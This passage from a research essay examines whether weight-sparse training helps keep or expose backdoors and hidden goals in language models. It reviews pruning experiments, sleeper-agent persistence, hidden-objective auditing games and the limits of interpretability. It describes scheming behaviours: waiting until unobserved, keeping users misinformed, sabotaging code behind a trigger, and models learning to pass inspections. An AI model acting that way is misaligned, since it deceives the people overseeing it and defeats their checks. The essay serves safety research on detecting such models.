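Sparse training partly meets the objection. The positions of the nonzero weights are not fixed in advance, so training selects from an enormous number of wiring patterns. For the network with a billion weights, specifying the pattern takes 11.4 million bits. But a fixed budget also fixes the number of nonzero weights, so nothing in training favors a model that uses 900,000 of them over one that uses a million. A penalty on each nonzero weight, as in the method of Louizos and colleagues, would let the number vary too and come closer to what the theory describes.

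Neither method does the exhaustive search that the theory assumes, so the resulting network may be much larger than the smallest one that could perform the task.

The smallest network that fits the training data might not be desirable anyway. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger showed results for translation models of different sizes. The smallest models that fitted their training data almost perfectly made the worst predictions on new text, and larger models did better. Hubinger took this as evidence that selecting for the fewest parameters produces models that generalise badly.

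That evidence doesn't transfer directly to weight-sparse language models. The experiment varied the width of dense networks and found the problem at the point where a network can just fit its training data. Gao and colleagues' models are far below that point. A million nonzero weights can hold at most about 27 million bits, and the training data contains 35 billion tokens, which leaves less than one bit per thousand tokens. These models have a different problem, which is that they lose accuracy because they have too little capacity.

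When Gao and colleagues train a model, a goal could also form early, while the model is still dense. Whether the goal survived would then depend on the tightening limit on nonzero weights. Experimenters can begin to study this by planting a hidden behaviour in a network and then making the network sparse.

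## Do planted hidden behaviours survive when a network is made sparse?

Making a network sparse doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In some image classifiers, the backdoor still works after so much pruning that the network can no longer classify images. In others, pruning removes the backdoor almost completely and does little harm to normal performance. The result depends largely on which weights or units are removed first, and on whether the network is still given inputs containing the trigger during pruning.

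### A backdoor that outlasts ordinary accuracy

In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on data in which 1% of the images had a small patch in the top right corner. In the basic version, they labelled all these images class 1, regardless of what the images showed. The trained networks classified ordinary images well but put most images with the patch in class 1.

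The researchers then used iterative magnitude pruning, which repeats three steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero.
3. Return the surviving weights to the values they had early in training, and start again.

Each round leaves 80% of the previous round's weights, so 10 rounds leave about 11% and 34 rounds leave about 0.05%. After the final cut, the researchers kept the remaining weights at their trained values instead of resetting them. They used the poisoned images throughout, because someone who suspects a backdoor may not have a clean copy of the data.

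Both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy survived the removal of up to 90% of the weights. Beyond 99%, the backdoor could outlast ordinary accuracy. One network with about 0.05% of its weights left classified only 11.38% of ordinary images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes, but it still assigned 94.49% of images with the patch to class 1. In a separate run with a grey patch, the backdoor still worked with more than 99.97% of the weights removed.

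A likely reason is that the backdoor needs only a few weights, because the patch always looks the same and sits in the same place. Detecting it gives the right training label for 1% of the images. Telling cats from dogs takes far more weights. Sparse training favours the parts of a network that improve training performance most per weight, so it should keep the backdoor.

Whether the backdoor survives also depends on how the network is pruned. Removing weights at random didn't preserve it, and neither did removing 40% of the weights per round, which Chen and colleagues think was too aggressive.

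### Using the surviving backdoor to find the trigger

Chen and colleagues used the pruned network to work out what the trigger looked like. They first had to recognise the right level of pruning without knowing the trigger. At each level, they trained a copy of the pruned network for ten more steps and blended the two sets of weights in different proportions. They then calculated a score from the training errors:

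score = highest error of any blend − average error of the two networks

If the two networks have errors of 0.9 and 0.8 and some blend of them reaches 0.95, the score is 0.1. Without a backdoor, the error should barely change across the blends and the score should stay near zero. The score peaks in the extreme subnetwork because even a little extra training weakens the backdoor there.

For each class, the researchers then searched for the smallest patch that made the network put images of random noise in that class. A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so the class that needs the smallest patch is the suspected target. They tested the recovered patch on real images. They also tried a "clean-label" trigger, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

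| Planted trigger | Network searched | Size of recovered patch (L1) | Success rate of recovered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | Dense | 196.8 | 71.4% |
| Grey patch | Extremely sparse | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| Coloured patch | Dense | 78.7 | 48.0% |
| Coloured patch | Extremely sparse | 29.8 | 99.6% |
| Clean-label | Dense | 48.6 | 9.6% |
| Clean-label | Extremely sparse | 14.0 | 99.8% |

Both the dense and the sparse network pointed to the right class in these three tests. On a face-recognition task with 1,283 people, the dense network pointed to the wrong person, while the sparse network pointed to the right person and gave a patch that worked 67% of the time.

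These results also help to rule out the possibility that the backdoor only seemed to survive because pruning had ruined the network and made it put every image in class 1. Such a network would also have near-chance accuracy and a high "success rate", but it would need no patch, and the recovered patches aren't close to zero. No class stood out, either, when the researchers pruned a network trained on clean images.

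The score failed to locate the right subnetwork in 3 of 10 runs with the clean-label trigger, and it gave a false peak in 2 of 10 runs on unpoisoned data.

In the same experiment, pressure to use few weights removed the useful skill and kept the hidden behaviour. This counts against the claim that sparse training makes hidden goals harder to keep. But it supports the claim that it makes models easier to inspect, because the hidden behaviour was easier to find when almost nothing else remained.

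In Chen and colleagues' tests, pruning reliably helped the search only when it removed the network's ordinary ability. An auditor could prune a copy of a suspect model that heavily, but the gain is little evidence that a sparse model that still works is easier to inspect. When they searched a sparse network that could still classify images, using the coloured patch, the search identified the wrong class. The patch it recovered worked only 8.6% of the time, far less often than the one recovered from the dense network. Results for other sparse networks that still worked were mixed.

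### Deleting units that ordinary inputs leave idle

Pruning can also remove backdoors. A trigger often activates neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle, so Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, ran a backdoored network on clean data and recorded how active each neuron in one late layer was. They then deleted neurons from that layer, starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean data had fallen by about 4 percentage points.

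The pruning went through three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so nothing changed. The next ones responded only to the trigger, so removing them disabled the backdoor while accuracy held. The last phase removed neurons needed for clean inputs. The backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has failed, and has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

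Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning (a short period of further training) on clean data. The table shows the backdoor's success rate after each treatment.

| Network and trigger | Untreated | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

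Pruning removes neurons that stay at zero on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a planted behaviour because these neurons have a slope of zero, so gradient descent doesn't change their weights.

Pruning works only if the backdoor has neurons of its own. Liu and colleagues tested this by building networks whose backdoors used the same neurons as ordinary recognition. A backdoor can share neurons by depending on how strongly a neuron activates, or by suppressing a neuron that is normally active. In the face network, pruning removed the backdoor only after accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning still helped, because clean inputs activated the shared neurons and so training changed their weights.

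Comparing the two projects suggests when pruning will remove a backdoor:

| | Favours removal | Favours survival |
|---|---|---|
| Data used during pruning | Clean | Still contains the trigger |
| Where the backdoor sits | In units of its own | In units that ordinary inputs also use |
| What goes first | Units that are idle on clean data | The smallest weights |

The weight-sparse training method of Gao and colleagues removes the smallest weights. It would keep a backdoor that still helped the model predict the training text, but would probably remove one whose trigger no longer appeared there. Whether a backdoor survives could therefore depend more on the contents of the training data than on the amount of sparsity.

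### Pruning backdoored language models

The evidence from language models is weaker. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One backdoor made it call a negative review positive when the sentence had an unusual structure, starting with a clause such as "when...". They deleted the attention heads that mattered least on clean reviews, then fine-tuned the model on clean data.

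After fine-tuning without pruning, the model still misclassified 41.7% of negative reviews that contained the trigger. The best of six pruning methods reduced this to 31.7%, with accuracy on clean reviews almost unchanged at 91.6%. But fine-tuning with larger steps and no pruning reduced it to 33.4%. For a second backdoor, triggered by writing in the style of the Bible or of poetry, the misclassification rate was 28.1% with the best pruning method and 28.2% with larger steps. Pruning therefore achieved little more than fine-tuning with larger steps.

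Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In some, a trigger such as the word "pls" stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. In others, the trigger made its answers harshly negative. A short, narrow round of training had created the backdoors, so the researchers expected them to occupy a small, separate part of a model, while general skills would be spread widely. If so, pruning should damage the backdoor first.

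They removed up to 90% of each model and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25. Unpruned models scored about 0.58. These are the results at 50%:

| Backdoor | What they pruned | Success before | Success after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | Attention heads | 21% | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| No refusals | MLP layers | 21% | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
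| No refusals | Individual weights throughout the model | 21% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | Attention heads or MLP layers | 46% | 26% | 0.44 |

The refusal backdoor fades faster than general ability, as Hughes and colleagues conclude, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest. When they pruned heads or MLP layers, the backdoor kept a third to a half of its success rate, while MMLU scores kept 55% to 61% of their margin over guessing. The backdoor also counts as successful only if the model carries out the harmful request, so a damaged model may fail because it can no longer write usable instructions, even if the trigger still switches off its refusals.

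The negative-tone backdoor held up about as well as general ability, keeping about 57% of its success rate against 58% of the margin. At 90% pruning its success rate rose to 61–81%, although the models were by then scoring no better than chance on MMLU. The image classifiers showed a similar pattern, but the cause here could be simpler. A badly damaged model might produce text that the judge, another language model, counts as negative with or without the trigger. The reported rates can't rule this out because they cover only prompts that contain the trigger.

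Other treatments don't reliably remove backdoors from language models either. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic found that planted backdoors survived ordinary safety training, including training on examples chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Training on those examples sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Spare capacity might explain this, but large models differ from small ones in many other ways, so the result is only weak evidence that a tighter limit on weights would help.

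### How few weights a harmful disposition needs

A behaviour that depends on few weights uses up little of a sparse model's limit, so it matters how compact harmful dispositions are. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, measured this in ordinary dense models. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, then gave each weight a score:

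score = weight × slope of the error on the harmful answers

A weight of 0.2 with a slope of −0.5 scores −0.1, so deleting it should raise the error on the harmful answers by about 0.1, making them less likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were important for ordinary tasks.

Researchers sharply reduced models' harmful answers by deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, even when they prevented the models from refusing. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000. Deleting the same number of similar-sized weights at random had no such effect. The weights they identified using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for violence. The models largely kept their general abilities, although they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests.

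These weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. Deleting all the others destroys the model, so the behaviour also depends on general language ability. After the behaviour was removed, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored it.

A further experiment, on emergent misalignment, comes close to the selection claim. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and identified the weights behind the wider misbehaviour. They then deleted those weights from the original models and repeated the fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but misbehaved much less on other subjects. Deleting the weights identified for one kind of advice often also reduced the wider misbehaviour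 caused by fine-tuning on another.

So deleting weights in advance can make a model less likely to acquire a harmful disposition that its training examples don't directly teach. But the researchers had to produce the misaligned model first to know which weights to delete, and random deletions didn't work. Training with a general limit on the number of nonzero weights doesn't use that information.

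A change to a network can also be compact without being sparse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, includes a minimal set-up from earlier work. This set-up freezes the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-weight model, and trains only a rank-1 adapter. The adapter is two lists of numbers. Multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other gives a change for every weight in a matrix, so 10,000 numbers can alter all 25 million weights in a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix. Because the change is dense, a limit on nonzero weights might make it hard to store in that form.

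### How far these tests are from sparse training

Most of these experiments take a network that has already learned the hidden behaviour and then make it sparse. A model that was sparse during training might never have learned the behaviour, or might have stored it differently. Chen and colleagues come closest to sparse training, because they retrain the network after every round of pruning. But the networks in which only the backdoor still works are useless, and a developer would stop pruning much earlier, when the backdoor and the useful skill both survive.

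Training may also favour planted behaviours more than goals that arise on their own. Poisoned examples reward the backdoor directly, so training that still includes them tends to keep the weights that produce it. No such examples teach a model to scheme, and a hidden goal that has no effect during training should be easier to remove than these backdoors. But a schemer's goal could be harder to remove, because the model's good behaviour depends on it.

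### An experiment that would test the claims directly

No one appears to have published a study of a weight-sparse language model trained with a planted hidden objective, but much of what such a study needs already exists. The study would need to compare sparse and dense models with the same architecture to isolate the effect of the limit on weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used such a pair, both from jacob_drori. It would also need to compare sparse and dense models with similar prediction error, as Gao and colleagues did, to check that the sparse model doesn't lose the hidden behaviour only because it is less capable.

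Today's sparse models are too simple for long-term plans, so the objective would have to be simple too. A model of Python code could learn to leave out a security check whenever a certain comment appears earlier in the file. All the models would see the same examples in the same order, and the experimenter would ask three questions:

| Question | Procedure | Result in favour of sparse training |
|---|---|---|
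| How readily do models learn the behaviour? | Vary the trigger's frequency from 1 in 1,000 files to 1 in 100,000 | Sparse models need more examples to learn it |
| Do they keep it? | Plant it while the model is dense, remove the trigger from the data, then tighten the limit on weights; give a dense model the same extra training | It disappears more often from sparse models |
| Can auditors find it? | Give both models to people who don't know the trigger | They find it more often or faster in sparse models, with no more false alarms |

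Each model should also learn a harmless skill that is as rare and complex as the hidden behaviour, such as using an unusual function after a different comment. If sparse models fail to learn this skill as often as they fail to learn the hidden behaviour, the sparsity limit is only making them worse at rare things in general. When testing whether models keep the behaviour, the experimenter would leave examples of the harmless skill in the data. A good result would be that sparse models lose the hidden behaviour and keep the skill.

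The experimenter should measure the bad behaviour both with and without the trigger, to avoid mistaking a broken model for one with a working backdoor. If the behaviour seems to be gone, the experimenter should then fine-tune the model on a few trigger examples. If the model relearns the behaviour much faster than a model that never had it, it has probably kept part of the mechanism.

The comparison needs several dense and sparse models, because chance affects what each training run learns. If half of the dense models and a quarter of the sparse ones keep the behaviour, a standard calculation gives about 58 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is feasible only with small models.

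For the auditing test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method of describing single weights is a natural starting point because it doesn't require anyone to name a behaviour first. But the auditors should confirm their suspicions in the full model, because jacob_drori found that pruning can produce a tidy circuit for a task the model never learned.

A harder version would test dispositions that the data doesn't directly reward. The experimenter would train sparse and dense models on harmful advice about one narrow subject and compare how often they misbehave on other subjects. The experiment would probably require much more capable sparse models than anyone has built.

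## Could inspectors find a concealed goal in a sparse model?

When Gao and colleagues announced their sparse models on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. The circuit for closing a string uses two neurons and two attention channels, and Kokotajlo presumed that "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" would involve many more.

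Gao and colleagues write that even on optimistic assumptions, their method would produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviour in capable models, because it explains every neuron and channel separately. They think AI systems may have to interpret these circuits. They also think capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

Size alone wouldn't make inspection impossible. If an AI system took one minute to describe each of the 0.9 million nonzero weights in a small sparse model, it would need 15,000 hours, and a thousand copies could finish in 15. It would be harder to combine those descriptions into an account of what the model is trying to achieve. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for would have to take four steps:

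| Step | Best result so far in a weight-sparse model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a suspicious part | Rules for single weights, written without choosing a task first | Nobody has reported finding a planted behaviour this way |
| Establish what it responds to | A neuron that detects numbers, with a rule for each of its nine inputs | The rules come from ordinary text |
| Trace what it controls | A full path from an opening quotation mark to the closing one | Researchers chose the task in advance |
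| Show that nothing else does the same | Deleting a circuit ruins the model's performance on its task | Another part could have the same effect on other inputs |

### Noticing a part and finding out what it responds to

An inspector could start with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules, each of which describes a single weight. Few of the sampled weights in sparse models have a reliable rule, but about a quarter of those whose removal changes the prediction error by at least 0.0001 have one. Weights with smaller effects are harder to describe, which is a problem if the hidden behaviour is rare.

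Descriptions of single weights can reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems just to detect numbers, but some of its nine input weights respond to single digits and others to numbers with two or three digits. An inspector with this much detail might notice if a neuron that detects dates had an extra input for one specific year.

But these rules describe only nearby tokens, and a part that helps a model detect whether someone is testing it would probably depend on the whole situation. The method might leave such a part unexplained, along with most of the other weights.

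### A trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on the one token in ten million where a trigger is present, and 0 on every other token. Its average activation is 0.0000005. Freezing it at that average changes almost nothing on ordinary text, because the unit is nearly always at zero.

Tests on text would probably miss the concealed goal. A sample of a million tokens has about a 10% chance of containing the trigger, and the inspector would need about 30 million tokens for a 95% chance. Even if the sample contained the trigger at its normal rate, and deleting the unit changed the error on that token by 8, the average error would change by only 0.0000008. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat effects below 0.000001 as noise.

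In a sparse model, though, the inspector can still look at the unit's connections. Suppose it has two incoming weights of 5, one from a channel that is 1 when the program handles passwords and the other from a channel that is 1 when the file is dated after 2030. It also has a bias of −5 and replaces negative numbers with zero:

| Passwords | Dated after 2030 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −5 | 0 |
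| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |

If the unit's only outgoing weight suppresses a channel that makes the model write a security check, the inspector can work out that the model may skip the check in password programs dated after 2030. The inspector can then write such a program, run the full model on it and see whether the check is missing, without having to come across the trigger by chance.

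In a dense model with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, the same unit would have about 2,048 incoming and 2,048 outgoing weights. Many of these could be interference, like the strong but useless link between "IN" and "utions". Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage of weight sparsity is having a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights. This may be the best reason to expect sparse models to help inspectors find hidden behaviour.

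A real case would be harder than this example. The inspector has to know what the two incoming channels mean, and their labels also come from ordinary text. A schemer's trigger might depend on a long chain of reasoning, in which case the last unit would read channels whose meaning depends on many earlier parts. If each part has ten incoming connections, tracing back three steps could lead to 1,000 parts.

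Silent units aren't rare either, because many neurons in Gao and colleagues' models are dead but still have connections. An inspector could rule some of them out by calculating whether any realistic input could activate them. The two inputs to the unit in the example can add at most 10, so if its bias were −12, it would never be active. The inspector would need to examine each remaining silent neuron more closely.

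### Following its effects and looking for a second route

After finding a suspicious part, an inspector has to work out what it controls. Sparse weights make its immediate effects easy to list, and the bracket circuit shows that tracing such connections can yield correct predictions about new inputs. But OpenAI acknowledges that much of its sparse models' computation remains uninterpreted, so the inspector might soon reach parts that nobody understands.

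Inspectors would find it even harder to show that no other part of the model has the same effect. In the story model, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them only slightly weakened the prediction. A hidden behaviour could also have backups elsewhere in the model.

In a sparse model, if 12 edges lead into the channel that controls the security check, an inspector can study all 12. But a model with the goal of weakening a program could also choose a poor encryption method or write passwords to a log file. Ruling out every route to one kind of sabotage therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the goal.

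### Readable parts with more than one purpose

An inspector might understand what every part does and still not know what the model is using it for. Many of the abilities a schemer needs are also useful to an honest model:

| Part of the model | Use in an honest model | Use in a scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether someone will review the work | Adds explanations for the reviewer | Waits until nobody is checking |
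| Represents what the user believes | Corrects a misunderstanding | Keeps the user misinformed |
| Compares the long-term results of plans | Avoids a quick fix that will fail later | Secures access that will be useful later |

Finding these parts would show that the model can scheme. To show that it is scheming, the inspector would have to find what makes the model rank one result above another. In a sparse model, this could be a few edges between a planning circuit and whatever represents the desired result. It could also be spread across many parts, or depend on conclusions that exist only in the model's activations while it runs. Current sparse models are too simple to plan like this, so they provide no evidence about which of these is more likely.

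### How auditors found a hidden objective in a dense model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a dense model and challenged auditors to find it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the model's two-stage training in their own audit of it, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

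1. The model read invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which are models that score answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditors have to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Finding the chocolate isn't enough.

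Three of four human teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to success. Anthropic cautions that these rates may be too high because the researchers also used this task while developing the agent.

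Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed when the interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, was trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when it was trained on data without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text, which wouldn't help an auditor who didn't have that text.

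Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool that uses two copies of the audited model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. An AI agent could find the objective using only this tool and conversations with the model, without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and this appeared in the descriptions as a known reward-model bias.

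The tool's descriptions sometimes contain false details, and a version trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. In the same experiments, sparse autoencoders trained on generic data found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so an auditor using them could understand individual features and still miss the model's goal.

A weight-sparse model doesn't need a separate autoencoder, so an inspector could avoid this blind spot. The model's units and connections are there whatever text the inspector has, but the inspector still needs text, or some other method, to work out what the units mean.

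### Talking to the model often works better

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of auditing tools on their 56 models with planted behaviours. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most successful extra tool, which used another AI to write varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. No tool that used the model's internals did as well as the best tools that used only its inputs and outputs.

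Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but gave little benefit overall. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two methods based on prompting reached 15. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Auditors also have to act on what a tool shows them. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The same failure could happen with a sparse model if its circuits were clear but the inspector didn't see why they mattered.

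These comparisons may favour conversation because many planted behaviours are easy to bring out. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases in a clinical setting and found that audits without internal tools succeeded more often on models that voiced their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

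If a model conceals its goal well, questioning should be less likely to reveal it, and tools that examine the model's internals might be more useful. To show that sparse training helps, researchers would still need to compare inspectors who read a sparse model's circuits with auditors who only prompt it. If they compared circuit reading only with other interpretability tools, sparse models could look useful even when a few good prompts would have worked better.

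### Can inspection prove that a model has no hidden goal?

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that interpretability has problems as serious as those of judging a model by its behaviour, including superposition and errors in the tools. Nanda is responding to the common argument that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda agrees that behaviour is an unreliable guide, but thinks neither approach is likely to give something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from an AI far more intelligent than people.

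Sparse training could reduce superposition, but proving that something is absent would still be hard. Researchers can find evidence for a deceptive circuit, but if they find none, they may have missed one. Commenters on Nanda's post discuss how much of a model researchers would have to understand, from 90% up to 99.99%. For a sparse model with 0.9 million nonzero weights, understanding 99.9% of them would leave 900 unexplained, which is 100 times the nine edges in the circuit for closing a string.

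One commenter suggested running only the part of a model that people understand, which would leave out any deception in the rest. In a weight-sparse model, researchers could do this by setting the unexplained weights to zero. At present, that would delete most of the nonzero weights, and the model would probably stop working. Someone replied that even a nearly complete explanation might be a very long list of small rules whose combined effect could be hard to predict.

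Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using, because it can provide evidence that other methods don't. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of scheming models and inspection misses 50%. If the failures are independent, using both misses 10%. If every scheming model that passes the behavioural tests also passes inspection, using both still misses 20%. A sparse model could therefore be useful even if inspectors often failed, as long as they caught some of the scheming models that behavioural tests missed.

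Commenters disagree about how valuable this would be. One thinks future models may reason in ways people can't read, which would make monitoring their written reasoning less useful, but prefers safeguards that don't depend on detecting deception. Another points out that companies train their models to seem friendly in their answers much more heavily than researchers train the models they build for auditing games. In commercial models, internal evidence might therefore be more trustworthy than answers, even though questioning works well in experiments.

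Nanda is less certain about what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve, for example by inspecting every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda describes moving the DeepMind team from trying to understand whole models to using methods it can test on specific safety problems. Gao and colleagues still hope to build one moderately capable model that people fully understand.

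### A sparse model trained only on deception

Because explaining everything a frontier model does would take too much computing power, Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model, with bridges to the frontier model, on a narrow subject such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They say this could be a valuable tool for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. No one appears to have published a test of the proposal.

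Refusal would be a sensible first subject because researchers can trigger it on demand. They could train the sparse model on requests that a model refuses and similar ones that it accepts. They could then change a channel that seems to represent harm and use the bridge to see whether the frontier model refuses more often.

Deception is harder because it isn't clear which text to use. News reports and novels about fraud would show how the frontier model represents other people's lies, but not necessarily how it would deceive its own developers. To get examples of the model itself deceiving people, researchers would first have to make it do so, and a well-concealed goal might not appear in any of those examples.

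The choice of honest examples matters too. If all the deceptive examples involved money and the honest ones didn't, the sparse model could learn to detect money instead of deception. Researchers would need pairs that differ only in whether someone is lying, such as two sales pitches with the same wording, one for a car that works and one for a car the seller knows is broken. If they then found a circuit in the sparse model, they would still have to check whether the frontier model uses it too.

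### Models that learn to look readable

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to have more weights with reliable descriptions. This might make the models easier for people to understand, or it might only improve their scores.

Deleting the weight that matters at "import" and "from" changes the average prediction error by 0.00042. If the same weight also served a hidden behaviour on one token in ten million, and deleting it changed the error there by 10, that would add 0.000001 to the average effect. The rule based on those two words would still account for 99.8% of the effect (0.00042 out of 0.000421), well above the 75% threshold. Training for a higher score would therefore do almost nothing to make the model separate the two uses.

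Training could also raise a model's score by moving complicated computation to parts of the model that the score doesn't cover. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured only weights in the MLP layers, so training on that score could push the computation into the attention layers. This could happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, since gradient descent will use whatever change raises the score.

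Limiting the number of nonzero weights is less risky in this respect, because it doesn't reward a model for giving inspectors a particular impression. But developers also compare models by how small or tidy their circuits are, and those choices can have a similar effect. Suppose 90 in 100 training runs produce an honest model, 8 produce a model with a hidden goal that inspectors can find, and 2 produce one with a goal they can't find. Here is what happens if the developers use the inspection in different ways:

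| Use of the inspection | Models that pass | Share of those with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 100 | 10% |
| Discard every model that fails | 92 | 2.2% |
| Train against the inspection, which makes 4 of the 8 honest and teaches the other 4 to pass | 100 | 6% |

Discarding models that fail the inspection makes the remaining ones safer, but the inspection can't find any hidden goals they still have. Training models to pass the inspection is worse in this example because it makes some detectable goals undetectable. The result would depend on how often training removed a goal and how often it only hid the goal from the inspection, and nobody has measured this for sparse models. Developers could measure it by planting known goals in sparse models, training the models to be readable, and then giving them to auditors whose methods weren't used in the training.
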